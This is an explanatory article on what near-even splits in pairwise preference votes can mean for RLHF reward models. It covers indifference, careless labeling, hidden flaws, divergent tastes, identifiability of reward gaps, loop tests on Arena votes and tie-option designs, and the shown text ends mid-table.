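# Telling genuine indifference apart from careless labeling in pairwise preference data

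## What a near-even split in preference labels can mean

Each record in pairwise preference data shows which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better. Chatbot developers use these records in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model toward answers people like when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

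The rater is whoever makes the comparison. For the best-known chatbots, raters are mostly paid workers whom developers hire through data vendors, and Lambert puts the cost of a smallish contract at about $500,000. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger open collections, in which more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged about 40,000 pairs. Ordinary users also supply labels. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) relies on such votes.

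The rater can be a language model instead of a person. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied labels for two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers using a written list of principles. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes later work in which an off-the-shelf language model supplied the labels, with results similar to those from human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue.

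Many projects let raters answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Before training, developers usually reduce each answer to one "chosen" response and one "rejected" response.

### From votes to a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. Developers train it on the comparisons so that chosen responses score above rejected ones, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have scores s(A) and s(B), then

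P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

Put another way, the log odds of choosing A equal the difference between the scores. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training minimizes a loss, which for each label is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

The loss is small when the model gave the rater's choice a high probability, and grows quickly when the model was confident and the rater chose the other response.

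| Score difference, A minus B | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.31 |

Suppose ten raters judge a pair, five choose each response, and all ten votes go into training. Each vote pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's. Taking that pair alone, the average loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. A near-even split, where about half the judgments favor each response, therefore trains the reward model to rate the two responses as about equally good.

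Whether the claim is true depends on the reward gap, the difference in underlying value between the responses as a rater would judge it after full consideration. Votes are only indirect evidence of the gap. At least five different situations can produce a five-to-five vote.

### Five readings of the same vote

Indifference is the interpretation that best fits the Bradley-Terry model. The rater has considered both responses and values them equally, or so nearly that the gap does not matter. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and the two answers are "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a rater who must pick one will choose arbitrarily. Such pairs occur in real data collection, and Lambert reproduces one that ChatGPT showed him in which the two answers were very close in content. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes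 that human preference datasets seldom allow indifference as an answer, so it often appears in the data as a choice.

Careless labeling means judgments given without enough attention to reflect the rater's own preference. Suppose a user wants three vegetarian dinners, and one answer lists three while the other lists two and a chicken curry. Anyone who reads both will choose the first, but a rater who clicks through without reading will choose it half the time. If a fifth of all judgments are random and the rest are careful, the better answer still gets 90% of the votes. Its share would fall to 55% only if the random share (the lapse rate) reached 90%. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for an even split among a hundred votes on a pair with an obvious better answer, unless the rater pool is very bad. With only four votes, carelessness is quite a likely explanation, because two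 inattentive raters are enough to produce an even split.

A near-even split can come from a hidden difference, where the reward gap is large but attentive raters miss it because it takes a lot of work to detect. For example, two scripts might each copy a folder to a backup drive and then delete the original, but only the first checks that the copy succeeded before deleting anything. If the copy fails, the second script destroys the user's files. The votes still come out near even, because both scripts are tidy and clearly explained, and both work when raters try them on a small folder.

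Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, and observes that the standard model treats both as small gaps. The second kind worries Xing more because a subtly misleading answer looks fine at a glance. Blaming the raters in such cases would be unfair, since they did what the task and the time allowed.

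Raters may also hold stable, opposed preferences that cancel out in the total. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a real pair that shows how this could arise. Someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer gave numbered factors to weigh and ran to 356 words, while the other took 53 words and came down to personal taste. Some people reliably want the long version and others the short one. If the pool holds equal numbers of each, the vote is even although hardly anyone is indifferent. Zhang and colleagues put this pair under "verbosity", one of ten causes of disagreement they found by reading pairs on which raters had diverged.

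The last and least familiar reading is incomparability, where neither response is better but they are not equal either. For example, a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. One answer bluntly makes the case for going, and the other makes no recommendation but helps her think about what she would regret. A thoughtful rater may find no common measure for the two. Incomparability differs from indifference in how a small improvement affects the choice. Fixing a clumsy sentence in one of two equally good answers gives an indifferent rater a reason to choose it, but fixing one in the blunt answer about the job leaves the rater as stuck as before.

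More than one of these readings can apply to the same pair. Of ten raters, two may be careless, three may have missed an error, and the rest may differ in taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide the possibilities differently in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. Starting from survey research, they first ask whether a label reflects any preference at all. They draw on a 1964 study by Converse, in which many respondents were asked the same policy question months apart and gave nearly uncorrelated answers. Converse called these "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no opinion but wanted to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater with no opinion may still be diligent, so this case doesn't fit neatly under either careless labeling or indifference.

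Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that raters may interpret the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they will disagree as consistently as people with opposed values would, and the sensible response is to rewrite the instructions.

How to treat a 50% split depends on its cause. If the answers are equally good, the pair should stay in the training set as a tie. Careless votes should be removed. If raters firmly disagree, it may be worth splitting the data by rater group. If the answers differ in a way the raters missed, the pair needs new judgments from people with more time or expertise.

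Most existing methods are built on one reading chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues exclude pairs from reward-model training when their averaged preference rounds to zero. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead treat the share of raters choosing each response as information worth reproducing. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, includes one that trains reward models on the dataset and looks for the pairs where the chosen response scores least above the rejected one, or below it. The method treats those labels as wrong and removes or flips them. Each approach is reasonable if its assumption holds for the pairs it is applied to.

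### Many raters once, or one rater many times

An even split between A and B can come from two very different groups of raters. In one group of ten, five raters always choose A and five always choose B. In the other, all ten waver, and each picks A about half the time. With one vote per person, both groups can split five to five. If everyone judges the same pair again a week later, the raters in the first group all repeat their answers, while those in the second do so only about half the time. The rate at which a rater gives the same answer to the same pair is called self-agreement.

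*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) builds its analysis on this contrast and proves that anonymous one-off votes cannot show which group produced them. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot show this either, because it can be derived from different sources of randomness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from raters who never waver. Each rater adds a personal bias to the true scores and picks the higher total, so all the randomness comes from which rater the project draws. The paper adds that the same formula follows from fixed scores and randomness in the comparison itself.

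Raters can change their choices, particularly when their preference is slight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Preferences they had first marked as slight were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the pairs marked "much better". The sample is small, but the result is in the expected direction.

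An AI judge's labels can also split evenly because of the order in which it sees the responses. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, gave three open-weight models the same pairs in both orders, and the models reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. A judge that always favors the first response would produce an exact 50% split over the two orders, whatever the responses were.

Most training sets do not show the split. Sun and colleagues describe the typical arrangement as one comparison per response, whereas Arena has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots. That gives Arena many votes on each chatbot, but a reward model has to score individual responses, and each of those has very few votes. In a typical training set, the necklace question would have a single label favoring either the long answer or the short one, depending on which annotator got it. A reward model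 could still pick up the division indirectly, from similar pairs with opposite labels, but no one inspecting that one record would suspect it.

Some datasets have several judgments per pair, but Jha searched for them and found few that also keep each rater's own labels. PRISM, a collection of conversations with people around the world, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judged the same item. MultiPref has four raters on each pair, and HelpSteer3-Preference asked for three to five. Even that many raters give only a rough estimate of how the population divides. If the population splits evenly on a pair, three raters drawn from it at random will still be unanimous one time in four.

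### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers commonly sum up how far raters concur with a single figure for a whole dataset. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It flatters the raters, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this, and its most common form is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

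Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each choose the first response half the time and agree on 75% of pairs, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5.

Correcting for chance can lower agreement scores substantially. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed on 78% of comparisons on average, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) averaged 0.39. Those averages imply chance agreement of roughly 64%, as happens when the judges all lean toward the same side. Human raters comparing pairs of generated videos for *WorldJen* (2026) agreed 66.9% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa, was 0.273.

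When raters answer on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more heavily than one between opposing slight preferences. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, including contested pairs.

Low kappa can come from careless raters, from attentive raters comparing equally good answers, or from raters with opposed tastes. High kappa may describe only the pairs that survived filtering. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) started with a weighted kappa of 0.489. They kept the three most similar judgments on each pair and dropped the pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then removed the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878. These last pairs were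 the near-even splits, and the final kappa can't be used to tell which of them came from inattentive raters and which from raters who judged well but differed.

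## What the votes alone can and cannot show

With unlimited votes on a pair, a project would know the exact share of judgments favoring each response and could rule out sampling error as the reason for an even split. It still would not know the size of the reward gap, because the share also depends on how closely the raters looked and how often they answered at random.

### Scores have no fixed unit

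The Bradley-Terry formula in its usual form has no term for how consistently raters follow their preferences. Adding one gives

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(gap / temperature), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

At a low temperature, raters nearly always pick the response they value more, and at a very high temperature they choose almost at random. Multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same positive number, such as three, also multiplies every gap in reward by that number, so the ratio of gap to temperature and the predicted vote shares stay the same. Votes alone can therefore determine the ratio, but not the gap or the temperature separately.

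Developers usually fix the scale of the scores by choosing a unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a broader family by setting the scale of the noise to one, and Sun and colleagues note that any other constant would only rescale the scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips, and rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation.

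Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, fix the unit differently. They estimate a weight for how much a user cares about each of several qualities in a text, require the weights to sum to 1, and estimate the temperature from the user's choices. In their set-up, the weighted difference between two outputs never exceeds 1. If they had fixed the temperature at 1, the predicted shares could only have ranged from 27% to 73%, however strong the user's preferences were.

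Indifference includes gaps too small to matter, so identifying it requires knowing a gap's absolute size, which votes alone don't give. If 55% of judgments favor A, the gap is 0.2 times the temperature. That is a trivial difference for very consistent raters, but for rushed raters it could be one they would care about on a second reading. Votes do give the relative size of gaps if the temperature is the same on every pair. In that case, a pair that splits 55 to 45 has about one-eleventh the gap of a pair that splits 90 to 10.

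### High temperature or random clicking

At any temperature, raters do better as the gap widens, and on a wide enough gap they are almost always right. A rater who isn't reading does no better on easy pairs than on hard ones, so this kind of error needs its own term:

p = (1 − lapse rate) × sigmoid(gap / temperature) + lapse rate / 2.

With a lapse rate of 0.10, ninety judgments in a hundred follow the choice model and ten are random, splitting about five each way. So however good a response is, it can get at most about 95% of the votes. Christiano and colleagues built this 10% rate into their reward model, reasoning that people make some errors at a constant rate even when the difference between the options is extreme.

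*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training agents from preferences, also gives its simulated raters separate settings for temperature and mistakes. A mistake reverses the answer instead of randomizing it. Reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as randomizing 10%, since half of the random answers would be right anyway.

The lapse term is standard in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive differences between stimuli. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, give lapse rates of 5% or less for trained adults, compared with 350 schoolchildren who got 19% of the easy trials wrong when listening for differences in pitch. If all those errors came from guessing, the children guessed on about 38% of the easy trials.

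Suppose attentive raters choose the better response in some pair 90% of the time, and a new group chooses it only 75% of the time. Doubling the temperature would explain the drop, because it halves the log odds from 2.2 to 1.1. So would a lapse rate of 0.375, since 0.625 × 0.90 + 0.1875 = 0.75. The pair itself cannot settle which explanation is right, but other pairs can:

| Share among attentive raters | Log odds | Share if the temperature doubles | Share if the lapse rate is 0.375 |
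|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |
| 99.8% | 6 | 95% | 81% |

On the very easy pair, the two explanations' predictions differ by 14 percentage points, and about 30 votes are enough to make that difference twice the standard error. On the 60% pair, they differ by 1.2 points, and reaching the same ratio takes nearly 7,000 votes. On the even pair, no number of votes would distinguish them. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains that lapses squeeze the curve of choices vertically but otherwise leave its shape unchanged. A higher temperature stretches the curve horizontally, so it still approaches 100%, but only at larger gaps between the options.

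The comparison works only if the pair is very easy. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* defines lapses as the errors that remain when making the task easier no longer helps, because people can also fail on the easiest items tested if they aren't sensitive enough to the difference. An 81% share on a supposedly obvious pair may just mean the pair was less obvious than its author thought. This is one reason to use control pairs whose answer is known in advance.

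A temperature shared by every pair, like a lapse rate, must be very high to turn a strong preference into a near-even split. The temperature would have to rise thirtyfold to bring the very easy pair down to 55%, and someone would notice because votes on the other pairs would also move toward an even split. A high temperature confined to a few difficult pairs is much harder to spot.

### When attention varies from pair to pair

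Xing allows for this with what the paper calls an attention-scaled model:

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × gap.

Attention here is a number, zero or higher, that can differ for every pair and acts as the inverse of the temperature. The default is a pull toward one response for reasons unrelated to its considered value, such as coming first or having a familiar format. The equation draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it seems worth the effort. Xing presents the equation as an approximation motivated by the theory, because the theory yields it exactly only under special conditions.

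Each share depends on three quantities, so very different pairs can get the same votes. The numbers below are invented. The second row could describe the two backup scripts from earlier, only one of which checks the copy before deleting the original.

| Pair | Gap | Attention | Default | Log odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly equal explanations | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
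| Two scripts, one with a hidden flaw | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A better answer against a longer, tidier one | 2 | 1 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 55% |

Xing proves that if defaults are unrestricted, the votes are compatible with every possible ranking of the responses, including the reverse of the true one. For any set of vote shares strictly between 0% and 100%, we can choose any rewards and attention values, then set each pair's default to the observed log odds minus attention times the gap between the chosen rewards. The result reproduces every share exactly.

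If defaults are ruled out, the majority on each pair must favor the better response. The votes still don't determine the size of the gap, because any gap in the right direction can produce the observed log odds with a suitable attention value. When the votes split exactly 50/50, even the direction is unknown, since the gap may be zero, or attention may be zero and the gap could be anything.

The same result shows up in the Fisher information, which measures how much a vote can reveal about an unknown quantity. Call the gap g, the attention a, and the probability of choosing the first response q. If the default is known, the information matrix for g and a has these entries, each multiplied by q(1 − q):

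| | Gap | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | a² | ag |
| Attention | ag | g² |

The determinant is a²g² − (ag)², which is zero, so the matrix has rank one at most. Votes can therefore be used to estimate the product of attention and gap, but not the two factors separately. Collecting a thousand votes on the same pair does not help, because it multiplies every entry by a thousand and the determinant is still zero. If the default is also unknown, the matrix becomes three by three but its rank does not rise, and votes determine only the sum of the default and the product of attention and gap.

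A larger neural network won't separate labelers' attention from the gap between the options, and neither will more votes of the same kind. A Bayesian prior would produce an answer, but how much it attributed to each would come from the prior, not the data.

Low attention means more votes are needed, even when its value is known. The information one vote carries about the gap is at most a²/4, where a is attention, so halving attention cuts that maximum to a quarter. Xing also gives a lower bound on the number of votes needed to tell which of two responses is better. For a gap of 4 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 21 votes if attention is 0.1 and more than 2,000 if attention is 0.01.

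When a pair's votes split nearly evenly because nobody can see the difference, extra votes from the same kind of rater add almost nothing. Such pairs can still look like good choices for extra labeling, because under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model a vote is most informative when the predicted split is near 50%.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Varying attention can also cause a reward model to make errors on pairs whose votes are sensible. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. There is no default, and the majority picks the better response in every pair. The shares below follow the example at a moderate level of attention, with the same number of votes on each pair.

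| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better response | Share predicted after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first, although A is better and about 60% of raters chose A over B.

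The error comes from the comparisons with C. Raters easily see that B is better than C, perhaps because C contains an obvious mistake that B avoids, but they have trouble seeing how much better A is than C. B therefore looks far stronger than A when each is compared with C. In a model that must give each response a single score, this indirect evidence outweighs the direct votes on A and B.

We can check for this kind of conflict by adding up the log odds around any closed loop. If every response has one score, the sum must be zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing proves that scores reproducing all the log odds exist if and only if every loop sums to zero.

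Training still returns scores when the sums are not zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that these scores give the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

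The ranking can therefore depend on which pairs a project happened to collect. In the example above, 50% more votes on A against B would put A first, even if no rater changed their mind.

### The loop test on Arena votes

Xing ran the loop test on public votes from Arena, treating each chatbot as one item. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons among 64 chatbots. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons, then kept the pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes and took the largest connected group. That left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

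The test statistic is the cyclic share, the share of the variation in log odds that no set of scores can reproduce. Vote counts are noisy, so some cyclic variation would appear even if scores fully explained the chatbots' true odds of winning. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from it, and computed the cyclic share of each. It averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of the sets. The real votes had a cyclic share of 4.2% (p = 0.008).

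This is decent evidence that no single list of scores produced these votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, and perhaps 0.0013 once Xing allows for noise. The result also depends on how one treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides raised the p-value to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

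It is weaker evidence that attention causes the loops. Xing points out that the votes pool many prompts and many people, and pooling alone can create loops. Suppose people with programming questions mostly compare chatbots A and B, while people who want poems mostly compare B and C. Each group's scores could be consistent, yet the pooled log odds could still fail to sum to zero around a loop. Xing also notes that the analysis covers only the pairs the platform chose to show.

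Most reward-model datasets can't be tested this way. A loop needs at least three responses to the same prompt, each compared with the others, and typical datasets compare each response only once. Without loops, scores can always match the votes, whatever the raters were paying attention to. A neural network links the pairs by giving similar responses similar scores, but a poor fit could then come from the network as easily as from the votes.

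### Adding a spread to each score

Some reward models predict two numbers for each response: a mean reward and a standard deviation, or spread, around it. The attraction is obvious for near-even splits. Two bland answers would have equal means and small spreads, while an answer that some people love and others hate would have a large one. In the Gaussian version, the value of a response follows a normal distribution, and

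P(A chosen over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that votes do not determine the means and spreads either. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, just as doubling the rewards and temperature does. Also, when the two means are equal, the formula gives a predicted share of 50% whatever the spreads are, so an even vote does not show whether the responses are bland or divisive.

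The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to judge each response on its own against two fixed standards. Say that "acceptable" sits at 0 on the reward scale and "excellent" at 2. If q₁ is the probability that a response meets the lower standard and q₂ the probability that it meets the higher one, let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve with those shares below them. Then

spread = (2 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂), and mean = 0 + spread × z₁.

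Suppose 84% of raters call response A at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent. These shares correspond to z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If 69% call response B at least acceptable and 31% call it excellent, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so B has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2. Votes between A and B would split evenly, even though B is twice as divisive. One standard would give only one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the spread. The distance between the two standards also supplies the missing unit.

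Fang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known means and spreads. Their model recovered both, and the models trained on comparisons alone did worse. Existing real datasets lack the labels they needed, so they had either an external reward model or an AI judge score every response, and set the two thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores.

The table shows accuracy for models with 3 billion parameters, using labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models, and PPE-P tests how well they predict human preferences.

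| Training data and test | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, votes only | Gaussian with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

The gains are large on RewardBench but small or absent on PPE-P. Adding a spread without the thresholds made little difference, as the theory suggests. Without the thresholds, the predicted means and spreads stayed strongly correlated, and adding them weakened the correlation. Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a chatbot and had a separate, larger reward model grade its answers. The answers stayed good throughout training with the two-threshold versions, but soon got worse with the plain Gaussian model and with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. Picking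 the best of several answers also worked better when the selection rule subtracted some of the spread from the mean.

It is less clear whether identifying the spread caused the improvement, because the extra labels came from capable judges and none of the comparison models received them. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7% when used directly, and the external reward model scores 93.1%. Some of the gain probably comes from knowledge passed on by these judges, although the HelpSteer3 model in the table did better than the judge that labeled its data.

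Near-even splits in particular call for caution for two more reasons. Fang and colleagues discarded every pair whose votes split exactly in half, so their models never trained on those pairs. They also assume in their proof that the threshold labels vary in the same way as the judgments behind the votes. In the real-data experiments, each label source gave each response only one score, so the votes are the only direct record of human disagreement.

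Even with real human labels, a large spread could mean that raters firmly disagree or that each of them is unsure. Absolute ratings wouldn't reveal a hidden difference either if raters overlook the flaw when they see the response on its own. For example, a rater who missed an unsafe deletion when comparing two backup scripts may well rate the unsafe script as excellent.

### When votes are enough

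Votes alone suffice if raters pay equal attention to every pair and have no default. The log odds on each pair are then the reward gap times the same constant, so they sum to zero around every loop, and the Bradley-Terry scores equal the true rewards apart from their unit and zero point. The ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps are therefore correct, and a true 50% share means that the gap is zero. A 50% share still means this if the lapse rate is the same on all pairs, but the lapses distort the sizes of the other gaps unless the model allows for them.

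A good fit does not prove that these conditions hold. Suppose raters pay equal attention to every comparison but like long answers for their own sake, so that each response gets a bonus that depends only on its length. Xing shows that a default of this form passes the loop test perfectly. The fitted scores then equal reward plus bonus, so a near-even split may come from comparing a good short answer with a mediocre long one.

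Pukdee and colleagues describe another way to get a perfect fit. If a developer draws the "chosen" responses from one source and the "rejected" ones independently from another, the Bradley-Terry model holds automatically. A response's score is then the log of how many times more likely it is to come from the first source than from the second. A stock phrase that only the first source uses would raise the score, even if nobody values the phrase.

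Project design can make the conditions more plausible. Showing every pair in both orders equally often keeps a position effect from favoring either response, but it does not correct for the effects of length or tone. It is reasonable to assume equal attention when all the pairs are short answers in the same format with differences visible at a glance, but not when the dataset also includes long code or medical advice. Interpreting a near-even split in such a mixed dataset requires evidence from outside the votes, such as how long the raters took to decide.

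## Offer ties and abstentions, and read them correctly

Letting raters report that two responses are equal gives the most direct extra evidence about a near-even split. Suppose ten people judge a pair on a form that makes them choose, and the vote is five to five. If the form had a "tie" option, the same ten might give one vote to A, one to B and eight ties, which suggests that most of them saw little difference. If they split five to five again with no ties, indifference looks unlikely, and firm disagreement or random clicking is a better guess.

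Projects can easily lose this information after collecting it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) discusses one way to rank chatbots from Arena votes that counts each tie as half a win for each side. Under that rule, both results above become five to five.

### Four answer formats

| Format | What the rater can express | The easy way out |
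|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which response is better | Pick one at random |
| One tie option | Also that the two are about equal | Call everything a tie |
| "Both good" and "both bad" | Also whether an equal pair is any use | Call everything "both good" |
| "Cannot judge", added to any of these | That the rater lacks the knowledge or information to compare | Skip whatever is long or difficult |

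Forced choice makes an indifferent rater invent a preference, and with one label per pair the invented preference is all the record shows.

A tie button changes where careless answers end up. In the earlier example of the vegetarian dinners, a fifth of the judgments were careless and the better answer still got 90% of the votes. If the careless raters all click "tie" instead, the better answer gets 80%, the answer with the chicken curry gets nothing, and the other 20% are ties, even though the two answers are not equally good. On a pair that really is equal, careless ties would do no harm, but nobody could distinguish them from careful ones.

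A single tie button also doesn't distinguish two excellent answers from two useless ones. Taste tests have the same problem. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes* describes a comparison of dishes made from white maize and from a more nutritious yellow maize, and notes that a paired test can't show whether people like either sample. The tasters therefore also rated each dish on a five-point scale of faces. Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons are rougher than such ratings, but they provide some of the information about absolute quality that preference votes lack. A "both bad" vote also shows the developer that the prompt needs a better response.

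An abstention means something different from a tie. Someone who can't read code can't tell whether the two backup scripts are equally good, but will probably call them a tie if there is no way to abstain. A "cannot judge" button lets them answer honestly. It won't catch every hidden difference, because a rater who reads code but misses the unsafe deletion will sincerely call a tie. Abstentions can also be a sign of incomparability, which a later section covers.

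### Who takes the easy way out

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Supporters expect it to reduce the pressure on people without a view to make one up, as Converse's respondents seem to have done. Critics worry that it encourages satisficing, which means doing just enough work to get past the question.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested the two accounts with nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose the "no opinion" option more often if they had less education, answered secretly instead of aloud, or put little effort into the survey. They also chose it more often on later questions. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. If only people without opinions had chosen it, leaving it out should have added noise, so some of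 the people who chose it probably had opinions.

Raters who label preference data work through long batches and may earn more by going faster. If a rater's ties and abstentions become more frequent during a session, the rater may simply be tired. A rater who abstains mostly on medical prompts may be following the instructions to abstain when they don't know enough to judge. These two raters could have the same overall rate, so projects should record when each abstention happened and what the prompt was about.

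Laziness is only one reason for choosing "don't know". *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* repeats a list that Krosnick and Fabrigar drew up in 1997:

- mixed feelings, when the scale has no middle option
- a neutral view, when there is no neutral answer
- failure to understand the question
- doubt about what the points on the scale mean
- satisficing

If a form offers "cannot judge" but no tie button, some indifferent raters will use "cannot judge" to report a tie. Raters who cannot judge may also choose a tie, especially if they were hired as experts and don't want to admit confusion. One article reports that studies still disagree about whether a "don't know" option affects data quality.

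Taste tests show that whether to offer a "no preference" option depends on the rest of the experiment. *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* recommends the option because it makes the results easier to interpret. *Age group determines the acceptability of protein derived off-flavour* left it out. Its participants tasted seven pairs of drinks, each with one plain sample and one containing an off-flavor, and the concentration rose from pair to pair. Forced choice suits that design because an even split is expected while the flavor is too weak to bother anyone, and the aim is to find the concentration at which people start to avoid it. A typical preference dataset has no such series to help interpret an even split.

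For most preference data, it therefore makes sense to offer both a tie and a separate "cannot judge" option. Krosnick and colleagues' results are a reason to make these options take as much effort as picking a preferred response, for instance by requiring a one-line explanation for every answer.

### Two models of ties

The Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities for only two answers, and statisticians have two standard ways to add a third. In the formulas below, g is the reward gap between A and B divided by the temperature.

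Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, has a threshold t, which is zero or higher:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(g − t)

P(B chosen) = sigmoid(−g − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)

The idea is that a rater perceives the gap with some noise and calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than the threshold t. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces this to Rao and Kupper's remark that some judges' senses are not sharp enough to detect small differences.

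Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule about choice instead of a theory of perception. Luce's choice axiom requires that the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the strengths of A and B, so adding a tie button must leave those odds alone. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With a tie parameter k, these requirements give

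P(A chosen) = e^(g/2) / S

P(B chosen) = e^(−g/2) / S

P(tie) = k / S, where S = e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + k.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that equally strong items tie with probability k / (2 + k). A k of 0.65 therefore gives 24.5% ties on equal responses, and so does a Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.5. (Chen and colleagues write Davidson's parameter as 2ν, so their ν would be 0.325.) Although the two models agree at a gap of 0, they give different results at a gap of 2:

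| Model | Gap | A chosen | Tie | B chosen | A's share, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, t = 0.5 | 0 | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% | 50% |
| Davidson, k = 0.65 | 0 | 37.7% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 50% |
| Rao-Kupper, t = 0.5 | 2 | 81.8% | 10.7% | 7.6% | 91.5% |
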